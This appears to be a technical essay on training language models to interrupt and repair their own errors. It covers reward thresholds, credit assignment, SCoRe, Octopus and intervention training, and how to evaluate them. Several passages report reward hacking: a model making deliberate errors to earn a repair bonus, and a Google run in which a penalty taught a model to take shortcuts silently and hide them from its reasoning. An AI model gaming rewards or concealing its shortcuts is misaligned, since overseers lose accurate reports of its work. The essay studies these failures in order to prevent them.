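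The method did not need a very accurate critic. On 100 hand-made examples, the main critic was right about 98% of the time and a weaker one, Llama-3-8B, 82%. Training with the weaker critic gave success rates of 2–4% on harmful requests, compared with 1–2% for the main critic, and about the same results on inserted harm. But each of the 100 examples has a severity rating, so they all seem to contain violations. If so, the accuracy figures reflect only missed violations, not how often the critics flagged harmless text. A critic that often flagged harmless text would reward the model for needless deletions.

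### When interrupting pays

The rewards imply a level of confidence above which the model should interrupt. Suppose the answer so far contains a violation with probability $p$, and an attempted repair succeeds with probability $s$. The expected reward for interrupting is

$$p\,[s - 0.2(1-s)] - 0.5(1-p)$$

and the expected reward for carrying on is

$$-p + (1-p)$$

Interrupting is better when

$$p > \frac{1.5}{2.3 + 1.2s}$$

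If repairs always succeed, the threshold is 3/7, or about 43%. If they succeed half the time, it rises to about 52%. Even if they never succeed, interrupting is better above 65%, because a failed repair loses less reward than a missed failure. That helps early in training, when the model still repairs badly and needs the practice.

The calculation assumes that the critic is always right, that the model interrupts at most once, and that an answer without a violation so far will stay clean. Its least realistic assumption is that this is the model's last chance to interrupt. RLBF doesn't penalize delay, so an unsure model can usually wait for more evidence, which is valuable for the same reason as in the stopping problem. But the deletion always removes the most recent tokens, so a late interrupt also removes the good text after the fault, and the model has to write it again.

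A critic's mistakes change the threshold for interrupting. Suppose the critic misses 18% of violations but never flags harmless text, and the model's repairs always succeed. Interrupting a real violation earns 1 if the critic caught it and −0.5 if the critic missed it, for an average of 0.73. Carrying on earns an average of −0.64, because the violations the critic misses are scored as clean runs. The threshold therefore rises from 43% to 52%. The weaker critic should make the model interrupt less readily, though interrupting still earns more when a violation is likely enough. This is consistent with the slightly higher success rates in the experiment.

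The same method works for any set of rewards. Let $C$ be the reward for a clean run, $A$ for a false alarm and $M$ for a missed failure, and let $R$ be the average reward for attempting a repair. The threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{C - A}{(C - A) + (R - M)}$$

The interrupt threshold depends only on the reward lost by interrupting a good answer, $C - A$, and the reward gained by interrupting a bad one, $R - M$, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change it. RLBF gives the same reward of −1 for missing an outdated pronoun as for missing dangerous instructions. If missing dangerous instructions earned −5 instead, and repairs always succeeded, the threshold for that kind of harm would fall from 43% to 20%. The model would then interrupt on much weaker evidence and raise more false alarms on that subject.

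An experiment with images suggests that models do respond to such thresholds. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to draw a picture, look for faults and either revise it or declare it finished. Their main version gave a 0.5 penalty for declaring a faulty picture finished and no bonus for correctly declaring one finished. Stopping therefore broke even only if the model was certain the picture was correct. They also tried adding a bonus for stopping at a correct picture and a 0.5 penalty for editing one, which in effect penalized false alarms. This lowered the break-even confidence for stopping to 50%.

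After equal training from the same starting model, accuracy was 82% in the main version and 79% with the added bonus and penalty. In the second version, 112 of the 116 failures were pictures that the model had wrongly declared finished. Each version was run only once, so chance may explain part of the three-point gap. But the model erred in the direction the threshold predicts, by giving up on pictures it might still have repaired, so a penalty on false alarms can be too high as well as too low.

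### Paying more for earlier interrupts

RLBF pays the same for a repair whether the interrupt comes one token after the fault or 500. Vermillion's proposal to pay slightly more for earlier interrupts could take this form, where $d$ is the correction latency in tokens and any latency above 200 counts as 200:

$$r = 0.6 + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{d}{200}\right)$$

For illustration, suppose a clean run earns 1, a failure repaired after 10 tokens earns 0.885, and one repaired after 190 tokens earns 0.615. These rewards satisfy the proposal's main condition, that a late repair should still earn more than no repair. The difference in reward changes the confidence threshold for interrupting very little. If repairs always succeed and the other outcomes earn RLBF's rewards, the model should interrupt above 44% confidence at a latency of 10 tokens and above 48% at 190.

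The clean run has to earn the most. If a quick repair earned 1.2, the model could earn more by writing the false date and correcting it than by answering correctly. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes a reward for correcting a flawed first answer and reports that this kind of exploit, making the first answer worse, occurred in the project's own code. Under the illustrative schedule, even an immediate repair earns only 0.9, so a deliberate mistake never increases the reward.

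GRPO complicates any plan to reward clean runs only slightly more than repaired ones, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four attempts at the same question include two clean runs, which earn 1, and two failures repaired after 10 tokens, which earn 0.885. The mean is 0.9425 and the standard deviation is 0.0575, so the clean runs get an advantage of +1 and the repaired ones −1. The difference of 0.115 has the same effect as the difference between right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. In this group, training discourages the interrupts along with the errors that made them necessary. If the other three attempts were a clean run and two missed failures, the repaired attempt would get about +0.94.

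This problem will grow as the model improves, because more groups will contain only clean runs and repaired failures. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so a small bonus would produce only small advantages, about ±0.06 in the first group. Vermillion doesn't discuss which version to use.

### Counting from the onset

The bonus also depends on what "earlier" means. Vermillion measures latency from the onset when evaluating the model, but describes the reward in terms of points in the trajectory, which a developer could take to mean position in the response. The table applies the same formula to both measures, which give very different results.

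| Onset | Interrupt | Reward by latency | Reward by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 180 | Token 190 | 0.885 | 0.615 |
| Token 5 | Token 100 | 0.7575 | 0.75 |
| Token 5 | Token 15 | 0.885 | 0.8775 |

If the reward depends on an interrupt's position in the response, the first interrupt earns the least, although it comes only 10 tokens after the fault. Such a reward also encourages false alarms near the start of the response. Even if it required a real error, it would favour making errors early, when correcting them earns the most.

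Alarms that come too early can also look impressive if nobody compares them with when the failure began. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on recorded runs of coding agents, including some in which the agent did something harmful or unauthorised, and marked the step where each of those runs went wrong. A monitor with 847 fixed rules flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but more than three quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. Only 23% of its detections fell within three steps after the onset, about the same as random timing would give (24%). Rewarding early position would have given this monitor a high score.

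A latency formula still needs a rule for interrupts before the labelled onset. If $d$ could be negative, the formula would give them a reward above 0.9. Treating them all as false alarms would be too harsh when the label may be several tokens late. *When2Speak* (2026), which trains models to decide when to join a group conversation, gives a bonus of 0.1 for a contribution up to two turns before the labelled moment and separately penalizes every false interruption. For written interrupts, a developer could similarly count the last few tokens before the labelled onset as a latency of zero and treat anything earlier as a false alarm.

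Latency also leaves out the failures that the model never interrupts. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared detectors of false claims, allowing each an average of one false alarm per 100 correct tokens. The best took 11–13 tokens to react to the onsets they caught, but every detector caught fewer than a third of them. Counting the missed onsets raised the delay to 56–66 tokens. The detectors missed this many even though the limit allowed frequent false alarms. The answers had about 120 tokens, so if the checks were independent, about 70% of fully correct answers would have triggered at least one.

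A model can seem quick by interrupting only on obvious errors, so missed errors need their own penalty. It can also become quick by interrupting on weak evidence, though in theory this need not gain much speed. By a classical bound that Itkin applies, an ideal detector with the same information would need about 1.3 tokens to detect an error if allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens, and about 2 tokens if allowed one per 1,000. Real detectors are far from this limit, so they face a much harder tradeoff between speed and false alarms.

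### Early pay without a price on false alarms

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a reward for speed in another setting in *MMDuet2*, where a model watches a video and decides after every few frames whether to say something. After supervised training, their model replied too rarely and often several seconds late. They then added reinforcement learning with a reward that was larger the sooner a correct reply came after the start of the relevant event. The reward also penalized repetition and speaking outside any event. On web videos, the score for timely and correct replies rose from 37.6 to 53.3.

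Liang, Homsi and Datta (2026), in *SHUSH*, showed that those penalties were too weak. If a reply during an event gains $\rho$ and a reply outside one costs $\kappa$, speaking pays when the chance of being right exceeds

$$\frac{\kappa}{\rho + \kappa}$$

This is the same threshold as before, with $\kappa$ as the loss from a false alarm and $\rho$ as the gain from a justified interrupt. The reward divides the penalty for false replies by the number of turns outside events, so each false reply loses less reward in a longer video. With two events and 100 turns outside them, a false reply loses 0.005 and a perfect, immediate reply gains about 1.31. Ignoring the penalties for repetition, replying then raises the expected reward whenever the chance that the reply is justified is above 0.4%. On one benchmark, MMDuet2 made 6,961 replies for 1,723 events.

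Liang and colleagues replaced this with a reward in which every reply has a cost. In its simplest form, it is

$$\frac{2 \times \text{credit for matched replies}}{\text{number of replies} + \text{number of events}}$$

and each event can match only one reply. One perfect reply to a single event earns $2/(1+1) = 1$. Three extra replies reduce this to $2/(4+1) = 0.4$. They trained one version that gave extra weight to missed events and another that gave extra weight to false replies. In the table, precision is the share of replies that matched an event, and recall is the share of events that got a reply.

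| Version | Replies per event | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMDuet2 | 4.04 | 16% | 65% |
| Extra weight on missed events | 1.63 | 32% | 52% |
| Extra weight on false replies | 0.71 | 42% | 30% |

The new reward also led both new versions to reply more often on a set of first-person videos where MMDuet2 made only about one reply for every two events. Their combined score for precision and recall was 0.42, compared with 0.25 for MMDuet2. But besides changing the penalty for false replies, Liang and colleagues removed the bonus for speaking early within an event, and they had to rebuild the starting model because the original was not public. The experiment therefore can't show how well a speed bonus would work alongside a proper penalty for false replies.

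A calculation gives some idea of how the two would interact. Take the illustrative schedule, with −0.5 for a false alarm, and assume that repairs always succeed. The model is 80% sure that it made an error 10 tokens ago, and another 20 tokens would settle the question. If it interrupts now, its expected reward is

$$0.8 \times 0.885 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.608$$

If it waits, it can repair a real error at a latency of 30 tokens or finish a clean run:

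$$0.8 \times 0.855 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.884$$

Waiting is better unless the model is more than 98% sure that the run will fail. If a false alarm earned as much as a clean run, interrupting at once would be better at any level of confidence, because the choice would affect only the bonus.

For some failures, 20 more tokens could do real damage, so 98% is too cautious. Making the bonus fall ten times as fast, by 0.015 per token, lowers the figure to about 83%. Over 200 tokens, however, that slope would reduce the reward for a repair from 0.9 to −2.1. A missed failure gets −1, so a model that detected its error late would earn more by not interrupting. A steep bonus therefore has to level off quickly. If it stopped falling after 50 tokens, even the latest repair would earn 0.15.

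## Which tokens should get the credit

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so rewarding a repaired answer to the Varden question reinforces the false "1921" along with its correction.

Other attempts at the same question partly offset this. In the earlier group of four attempts, "1921" appeared in one repaired answer and two uncorrected ones, with advantages of +1, −1 and −1. Its average was therefore about −0.33, while the direct answer got +1. More generally, suppose a share $f$ of the attempts contain the error, the model repairs a share $s$ of those, and all other attempts are right. The mean reward is $1 - f(1-s)$, and the average reward of the attempts with the error differs from it by

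$$s - [1 - f(1-s)] = -(1-f)(1-s)$$

If half the attempts contain the error, this is −0.25 when the model repairs half of them, −0.05 when it repairs 90%, and zero when it repairs them all. As the model gets better at repairing an error, training discourages the error less.

A more exact method would credit each part of the attempt according to how much it changed the chance of success. The numbers in this example are invented.

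| Latest part of the answer | Chance of success afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| "The Salt Road appeared in" | 60% | |
| "1921." | 20% | −0.4 |
| "No," | 90% | +0.7 |
| "it appeared in 1954." | 100% | +0.1 |

The credits add up to 0.4, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.6. Uniform credit, before any division by the standard deviation, would give +0.4 to every part, including the false date. But to estimate these chances, the model has to continue many times from each point. At 32 continuations per step, a 50-step attempt would need 1,600. Most methods therefore choose which tokens to train using rules that take less compute.

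### The SCoRe bonus

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, an early method that gave a bonus for improving an answer. It trained Gemini models to answer each question twice. After the first answer, the model received a fixed instruction to rewrite the solution because it might contain an error. The model was correcting a complete answer when prompted, not interrupting itself, but the method faced the same problem of deciding which tokens should get the credit.

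Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of the test problems from MATH on its first attempt and only 41.4% on its second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones nearly stopped the model from making right answers wrong, but the second attempt was still only 1.8 points better than the first. After fine-tuning that also included pairs in which both answers were right, the second attempt never changed whether the answer was right.

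Reinforcement learning on the second answer's correctness also failed to teach correction. Both answers became more accurate, but the gain from the first to the second did not grow. The model can earn the reward by fixing a wrong first answer, or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. The two strategies work equally well on the training problems, and the model learned to repeat itself. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

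SCoRe tries to prevent the collapse in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and holds the first answer in place with a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the original model. The model can then gain only by writing better second answers. The second stage rewards both answers. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer earns

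$$r_2 + 10(r_2 - r_1)$$

A repair therefore earns 11, a repeated right answer 1, a repeated failure 0, and a spoiled right answer −10.

These rewards could encourage deliberate errors if the first answer were credited with the total for both answers. A wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11, while two right answers would earn 2, so a deliberate error would increase the expected reward whenever the chance of correcting it was above 2/11, or about 18%. SCoRe avoids this because the first answer gets credit only for its own correctness.

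With the bonus, the second answer's reward equals $11r_2 - 10r_1$. Because $r_1$ is already fixed when the model starts writing that answer, the $r_1$ term has no effect, on average over many samples, on what the model learns to write there. The bonus mainly makes a right second answer count 11 times as much, whether the first was right or wrong, so the second answer's reward outweighs the KL penalty and the reward for the first answer.

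After training, accuracy was 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. The model corrected a wrong answer on 5.8% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.4%. The 4.4-point gain between attempts fell to 2.6 points without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage. On HumanEval, a programming test, a Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained the same way went from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts.

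### When a deliberate mistake pays

*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model, to give both answers in a single response. With this method, called Octopus, the model writes its reasoning and an answer, then a correction marker, then new reasoning and a second answer. The user doesn't have to ask for the correction, but it still comes only after a complete first answer.

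Useful corrections were very rare before this training. When Ding and colleagues appended "Wait" to answers from a related reasoning model, the model changed a wrong answer to a right one in 0.3% of all cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 0.2%. Since about 20% of the answers were wrong, "Wait" led to a correction for roughly one wrong answer in 67, while "Alternatively" led to none. The rate stayed below 1% after reinforcement learning with a prompt that encouraged correction. If attempts are independent, a rate of 0.3% means that only about 2.4% of groups of eight attempts would contain a useful correction, so GRPO would hardly ever have one to compare with the other attempts.

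The researchers first taught the model the format, then tried a reward that depended only on the second answer. As with SCoRe, the model didn't learn to correct itself, and accuracy before and after the marker stayed almost the same throughout training. Next, they tried a reward table from SRPO, an earlier method.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.75 |
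| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −0.25 |

A repair earns more than getting the answer right twice. Suppose the model knows the right answer and would keep it if it gave it first. An honest first answer then earns 0.75. If the model gives a wrong answer instead and repairs it with probability $q$, it earns

$$q \times 1.0 + (1-q) \times 0 = q$$

A deliberate error has a higher expected reward than the honest choice when $q$ exceeds 75%. The threshold is lower if the model sometimes changes right answers to wrong ones. If it keeps a right answer with probability $k$, the honest choice has an expected reward of $0.75k - 0.25(1-k) = k - 0.25$. At $k = 0.9$, the threshold is 65%.

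A model that has just solved a problem can almost always correct a wrong answer to it. After about 200 training steps, the model began to make deliberate errors. In one published example, the question gives the ratio of two lengths as 2:5 and the longer length as 25. In its reasoning, the model correctly finds that the shorter length is 10 and names option B. It then gives D as its answer, writes the correction marker, solves the problem again and answers B. This response earned a reward of 1.0, whereas answering B both times would have earned 0.75. Training became unstable, and the model's reasoning eventually got worse.

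More exact credit would not have prevented this, because the reward itself favors the error. If the model can repair an error 95% of the time, writing the wrong answer raises its expected reward from 0.75 to 0.95, so exact credit for that answer would be +0.2. The schedule in the previous section avoids this by giving the highest reward to a clean run. Octopus keeps the SRPO table but changes which tokens can receive credit from it.

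### Recombining attempts and masking the first answer

Octopus makes corrections common by combining parts of different attempts. The model writes eight responses to a question, each with a first and a second answer. Any first answer can be paired with any second answer, so eight responses give 64 combinations.

Suppose four responses give a right answer both times and four give a wrong answer both times, so none contains a repair. Pairing each of the four wrong first answers with each of the four right second answers gives 16 repairs. Octopus keeps the eight original responses and adds eight combinations, chosen so that half of the resulting 16 responses end in a right answer. Here it would add four repairs and four combinations that end in a wrong answer.

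This works only if the second answer makes sense after any first answer, so it has to be a complete new solution. The 10,000 examples used to teach the format encouraged complete solutions, because the larger model that wrote the second solutions could see the correct answer and was told not to mention the first solution. The trained model therefore practises solving the problem again more than saying what went wrong, although in one example it notes that it missed a value in a chart.

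An interrupt partway through an answer would be harder to recombine with other attempts. For example, "No, 1921 is the year of her birth" makes sense only after an answer that gave 1921. A developer could pair a failure with a repair from another attempt that made the same error, but rare errors would have few matching repairs.

The second part of the remedy is a loss mask. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, it covers the whole first answer, so a deliberate error gets no credit even if its repair earns a reward of 1.0. A KL penalty also keeps the first answer close to the original model's. The second stage removes the penalty and trains on some first answers again, as the table shows.

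| First answer | Second answer | Tokens trained in stage 1 | Tokens trained in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Second answer | Second answer |
| Right | Right | Second answer | Both answers |
| Wrong | Wrong | Second answer | Both answers |
| Right | Wrong | Second answer | Second answer |

The first answer shares in the credit only when both answers are right or both are wrong. Training then can't reinforce an error that the second answer corrected, or discourage a right answer that the second answer replaced with a wrong one.

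The published rewards still seem to leave one gap. Suppose all eight second answers are right, but two of the first answers were wrong. The mean reward is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.75 + 2 \times 1.0}{8} = 0.8125$$

so the six responses that were right both times fall below the mean. With GRPO's scaling, their advantage is about −0.58. In stage 2 this reaches their first answers, so training would discourage right first answers. Recombination can't help here, because every combination also ends in a right answer. Ding and colleagues treat such groups as having no advantage to learn from, which is true only when the reward ignores the first answer. Unless their code handles these groups differently, the problem would grow as the model improves and more groups end entirely in right answers. In mixed groups, the balancing prevents it. Half the responses then earn zero or less, so the mean can't exceed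 0.5.

### What Octopus gained

The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks of mathematics and image understanding. The main comparison is with GSPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Training | Responses generated per question | Average score | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.2 | – |
| GSPO | 8 | 66.6 | 753 |
| GSPO | 16 | 70.7 | 1,323 |
| SRPO | 16 | 68.3 | 1,543 |
| Octopus | 8 | 71.7 | 958 |

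Octopus scored one point higher than GSPO with 16 responses and took about 28% less time per step. Without recombination, its average fell to 67.4. Choosing the combinations at random gave 68.6, so more examples explain only part of the gain, and selecting useful repairs matters more. Skipping the first stage gave 69.8. Fine-tuning on the format alone gave 63.4, so most of the model's improvement came from reinforcement learning.

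It is less clear how much of the final score comes from correction, since GSPO came within a point of Octopus without any special training in correction. On the MMStar benchmark, Octopus was more accurate after the marker than before it, and adding further markers raised accuracy again, so the second answers do help. They also add little text. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, Octopus's responses averaged 1,063 tokens, compared with 1,041 for GSPO with 16 responses.

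The masks are easy to apply because they work on complete answers. For an interrupt partway through an answer, the developer would have to know where the fault starts. If the mask starts too late, training rewards the unmasked part of the error when the model corrects it. An agent's tool calls provide clearer boundaries, which is partly why ReTRAIL can reward an agent's actions and its reflections separately.

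### Correcting the step that went wrong

Masking keeps credit away from an error but doesn't show the model what to write in its place. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has the model propose a replacement for the faulty step, then trains it on that replacement. It focuses on problems so hard that the model never solves them. At the start of training, more than 80% of the groups contained no correct attempt, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. Yet more than 60% of the failed attempts contained no error in their first fifty steps.

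The method, called intervention training, works as follows:

1. The model attempts a problem and fails.
2. The same model compares its attempt with a reference solution, checks each step and identifies the first wrong one.
3. It writes a single step to replace it. The researchers discard the replacement if it contains the final answer.
4. The model continues from the replacement 32 times. The example stays in the training set only if at least one continuation succeeds.
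5. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the correct steps before the error and on the replacement step.
6. Ordinary GRPO follows for 400 steps.

In step 2, the model only has to notice where its reasoning departs from a correct solution; it doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for every step. They first tested the replacements on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each.

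| Where the model continued from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The start of the problem | 0.098% | 40 |
| Just after the wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.073% | 31 |
| The replacement step | 1.56% | 80 |
| A replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |

The replacement made the success rate about 22 times as high as continuing after the wrong step. Removing the wrong step and letting the model try again made almost no difference. An interrupt would therefore achieve little on problems this hard unless the model also knew what to do next. Most of that knowledge came from the reference solution, since replacements written without it were far less useful. A larger model with 30 billion parameters wrote better replacements, which gave a success rate of 2.87%.

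### Which part of the correction to train on

Yang and colleagues also compared different choices of tokens for the fine-tuning, testing each version on 235 problems.

| Tokens trained | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps and replacement | 7.71% | 202 |
| Replacement only | 2.87% | 162 |
| Correct steps, replacement and the rest of the solution | 2.31% | 111 |

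Training on the rest of the solution did the most harm. Yang and colleagues think copying a complete solution limits how much the model explores other ways to finish, and the reinforcement learning that follows depends on varied attempts.

Training on the replacement alone also did much worse than training on both the replacement and the steps before it. If fine-tuning doesn't reinforce those steps, the model may begin the problem differently and never reach the point where the replacement fits. Masking the correct text before an error does little harm in the earlier example, where clean runs train the model on the same opening words. Yang and colleagues had no clean runs, because the model had never solved these problems. A developer who lacks clean runs should probably train on the correct prefix and mask only the fault.

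The final training set had 1,076 problems. The table shows results after reinforcement learning, averaged over four competition-level mathematics benchmarks. Two score single attempts, and the other two count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

| Preparation before or during reinforcement learning | Four benchmarks | Training problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 25.1 | 5.5 |
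| None | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| Hints from reference solutions | 29.9 | 23.1 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Fine-tuning on complete rewritten solutions | 28.7 | 23.2 |
| Intervention training | 34.9 | 28.8 |

Intervention training beat ordinary reinforcement learning by about three points on the benchmarks. Yang and colleagues report a gain of 5.5 points because their average includes the training problems. The other methods also did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the training problems, but worse on the benchmarks. One likely reason is that their training text differed more from what the model would have written itself. A replacement step usually has fewer than 200 tokens, while a full attempt averages almost 7,000, so nearly all the text in an intervention example is the model's own.

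Like the cuts just before the onset, these examples leave out the faulty step, so they teach the model to avoid the fault. To teach an interrupt, a developer could keep the faulty step, mask its loss, and add an interrupt after it. The comparison with a reference solution would still locate the fault and supply the repair. Yang and colleagues did not test this version. It might also require training on different tokens, since they assume the prefix is correct when they argue for training on it.

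### When admitting a fault costs reward

Training can also assign the wrong credit to the interrupt itself. Because an interrupt makes an error visible, a judge that penalizes visible errors may teach the model to stop mentioning them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case in a training run at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get the reward without properly doing the task. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason for not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

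Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any released model. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the first run.

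If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The use of words about shortcuts fell much further than that, so the model may also have described them more briefly or in different words. A developer who counted only those words would have concluded that the training was working.

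This may happen even without a penalty on wording. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that adding a KL penalty led a model to take shortcuts while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. SCoRe and Octopus use KL penalties on the first answer, so anyone who adapts these methods for interrupts should check that the reasoning still matches what the model does.

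The same pressure could act on visible interrupts. Suppose the model writes the false date in its reasoning but gives 1954 as its answer. If it says "No, that is her year of birth", the illustrative schedule in the previous section gives a reward of 0.885 for a quick repair. If it switches to 1954 without comment, a judge that checks only for interrupts and final answers will treat the run as clean and give a reward of 1. Training would then favour the silent bypass that Jia and Mu found in mathematics, and the number of interrupts would fall, which could be mistaken for the model making fewer errors. A penalty for false alarms adds to this pressure because it applies only to visible interrupts.

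The Google run doesn't test this directly. It penalized talk about shortcuts, and although the shortcuts themselves earned reward, mentioning them added nothing to it. An interrupt often helps the model reach the right answer, so the task reward favors keeping it. That benefit is much smaller when the model can fix the error silently, and it disappears when the judge would have accepted the faulty answer. As with confessions, the risk is therefore greatest for failures that the task reward encourages.

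The developer can reduce the pressure to hide errors by having the judge look for the fault on its own and give a silent repair less reward than an open one. Assigning credit separately to different tokens can also help. If the judge can locate the onset, it can apply the penalty for the error to "1921" and credit the interrupt only for what followed. An interrupt would then never receive less reward for revealing a real error, although a false alarm could still carry a penalty.

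## How to test trained interrupts

A model may interrupt itself less often because it makes fewer errors or because its errors are better hidden. Counting interrupts can't distinguish the two, so a test of the training should start from the failures. An outside judge marks where each failure begins. The tester then separately measures whether the model detected it, how quickly, whether the repair worked, and how much harm false alarms caused, since a model can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

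| Question | Measure | Attempts to count |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model notice? | Share with an interrupt after the onset | All that contain an error |
| How soon? | Tokens from onset to interrupt | All that contain an error, including the missed ones |
| Did the repair work? | Share that end correctly, with the error withdrawn | Those with an interrupt after the onset |
| What did false alarms cost? | Share with any interrupt, and the change in accuracy and length | Those without an error |

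The judge has to mark the onset of the failure based on the facts, not on where the model stopped, or every interrupt will look fast. Even then, the labels are imprecise. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied answers that fall into endless repetition, a failure with a fairly clear beginning. When human reviewers agreed with an AI judge that an answer had failed, they still moved the onset in 8–26% of cases, depending on the model.

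Corrections written in ordinary phrases are harder to count than correction tokens or tool calls. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* describes a search for words such as "wait", "mistake" and "incorrect". A manual check of 100 matches found that 94% were genuine corrections, but because it covered only matches, it couldn't detect corrections that the search missed. For example, "No, 1921 is the year of her birth" contains none of the listed words, so a tester should also read some answers that produced no match.

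Noticing a mistake and repairing it need separate grades. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) grades whether the model went back, admitted the mistake, reasoned correctly and reached the right answer. A model that reaches the right answer without admitting the mistake may have silently bypassed it, while one that admits the mistake but still gets the answer wrong has failed to repair it. For factual claims, Prasad and colleagues had an AI judge count a reply that only added detail as maintaining the claim, so a model can't pass by elaborating on a false date.

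### Why average latency can mislead

Suppose two models face the same 100 failures. Model A catches 90 of them after an average of 40 tokens, and model B catches 30 after an average of 5. By average latency, B is eight times as fast, but it lets 70 failures run to the end. If an uncaught failure continues for 200 tokens after its onset, the average amount of faulty text per failure is

$$\text{A: } 0.9 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 200 = 56$$

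$$\text{B: } 0.3 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 200 = 141.5$$

This follows Itkin in counting everything the model wrote after the onset of a missed failure as faulty text. The ranking depends on the length of the answers. B would produce less faulty text if uncaught failures ran for fewer than about 58 tokens. For an agent's irreversible actions, the share of failures caught before the tool call is the more useful figure.

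Model B could be an earlier version of model A. Suppose further training leaves B's 30 catches at 5 tokens and adds 60 harder ones at an average of 57.5. Average latency over all 90 catches then rises from 5 tokens to 40, although no failure takes longer to catch than before. Vermillion predicts that average latency will fall at every stage of the curriculum, so by that measure the training would appear to have failed even though it succeeded.

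Vermillion also proposes plotting the full distribution, which avoids the problem. The plot would show the share of all failures caught within 5 tokens, within 50 and so on, with missed failures included in the total but never counted as caught. A median also works if missed failures are ranked as slower than any caught one. Model B then has no median latency, because it misses most failures.

The choice of measure changes the ranking of real detectors too. With one false alarm allowed per 100 correct tokens, Itkin's recurrent network reacted in 11.5 tokens but caught only 24% of onsets. A simpler classifier that scored each token separately took 17.9 tokens and caught 40%. (Itkin's summary puts every detector below a third, but the detailed results give 40% for this one.)

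*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines delay as the average share of steps the model has completed when a correct alarm comes. This measure leaves out missed failures and reflects the alarm's position in the attempt rather than reaction time.

### How many interrupts are warranted

When failures are rare, a model can catch nearly all of them and still be wrong most times it interrupts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers fail. The model catches 90% of the failures and interrupts 5% of the other 980 answers, which makes 18 correct interrupts and 49 false alarms. The share of warranted interrupts is

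$$\frac{18}{18 + 49} \approx 27\%$$

The same model looks much better on a test set with more failures.

| Share of answers that fail | Correct interrupts per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |

Whether 27% is acceptable depends on what happens after a false alarm. If the model repairs half of the failures it catches and spoils 5% of the good answers it interrupts, it gains nine correct answers and loses two or three, raising the total from 980 to about 987. If each false alarm ended the attempt instead, the total would fall to 940. The tester therefore has to let the model finish the good answers it interrupts and compare them with answers from the same model without interrupts.

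A sample of 1,000 ordinary answers is also too small to measure detection. If the model catches 18 of 20 failures, its true detection rate could be from about 70% to 97%. A tester can measure detection on a set with many failures, measure false alarms on ordinary requests, and combine the two using the failure rate in actual use. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one clean answer in 1,000 triggers an interrupt, the tester needs about 3,000 clean answers with no false alarms.

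A fair comparison between two models also needs equal false-alarm rates, since either could catch more failures by interrupting more readily. De Negri and colleagues set each monitor's threshold on one group of responses so that at most 5% of the healthy ones triggered an alarm. They then applied the same threshold to new responses and compared the alarms with the onsets of failure. For a model with a correction token, a logit bias could serve as the threshold.

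AUROC, a common score, can be badly misleading because it doesn't measure whether an alarm comes in time. It is the chance that a failing response gets a higher score than a healthy one. In their results on Apertus-8B, a probe of the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.9994, and a rule that flagged only the last token of any response that reached the length limit had 0.9990. But the probe's first alarm typically came 172 tokens before the onset of failure, while the rule's came 3,276 tokens after it.

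### The fictional-database experiment

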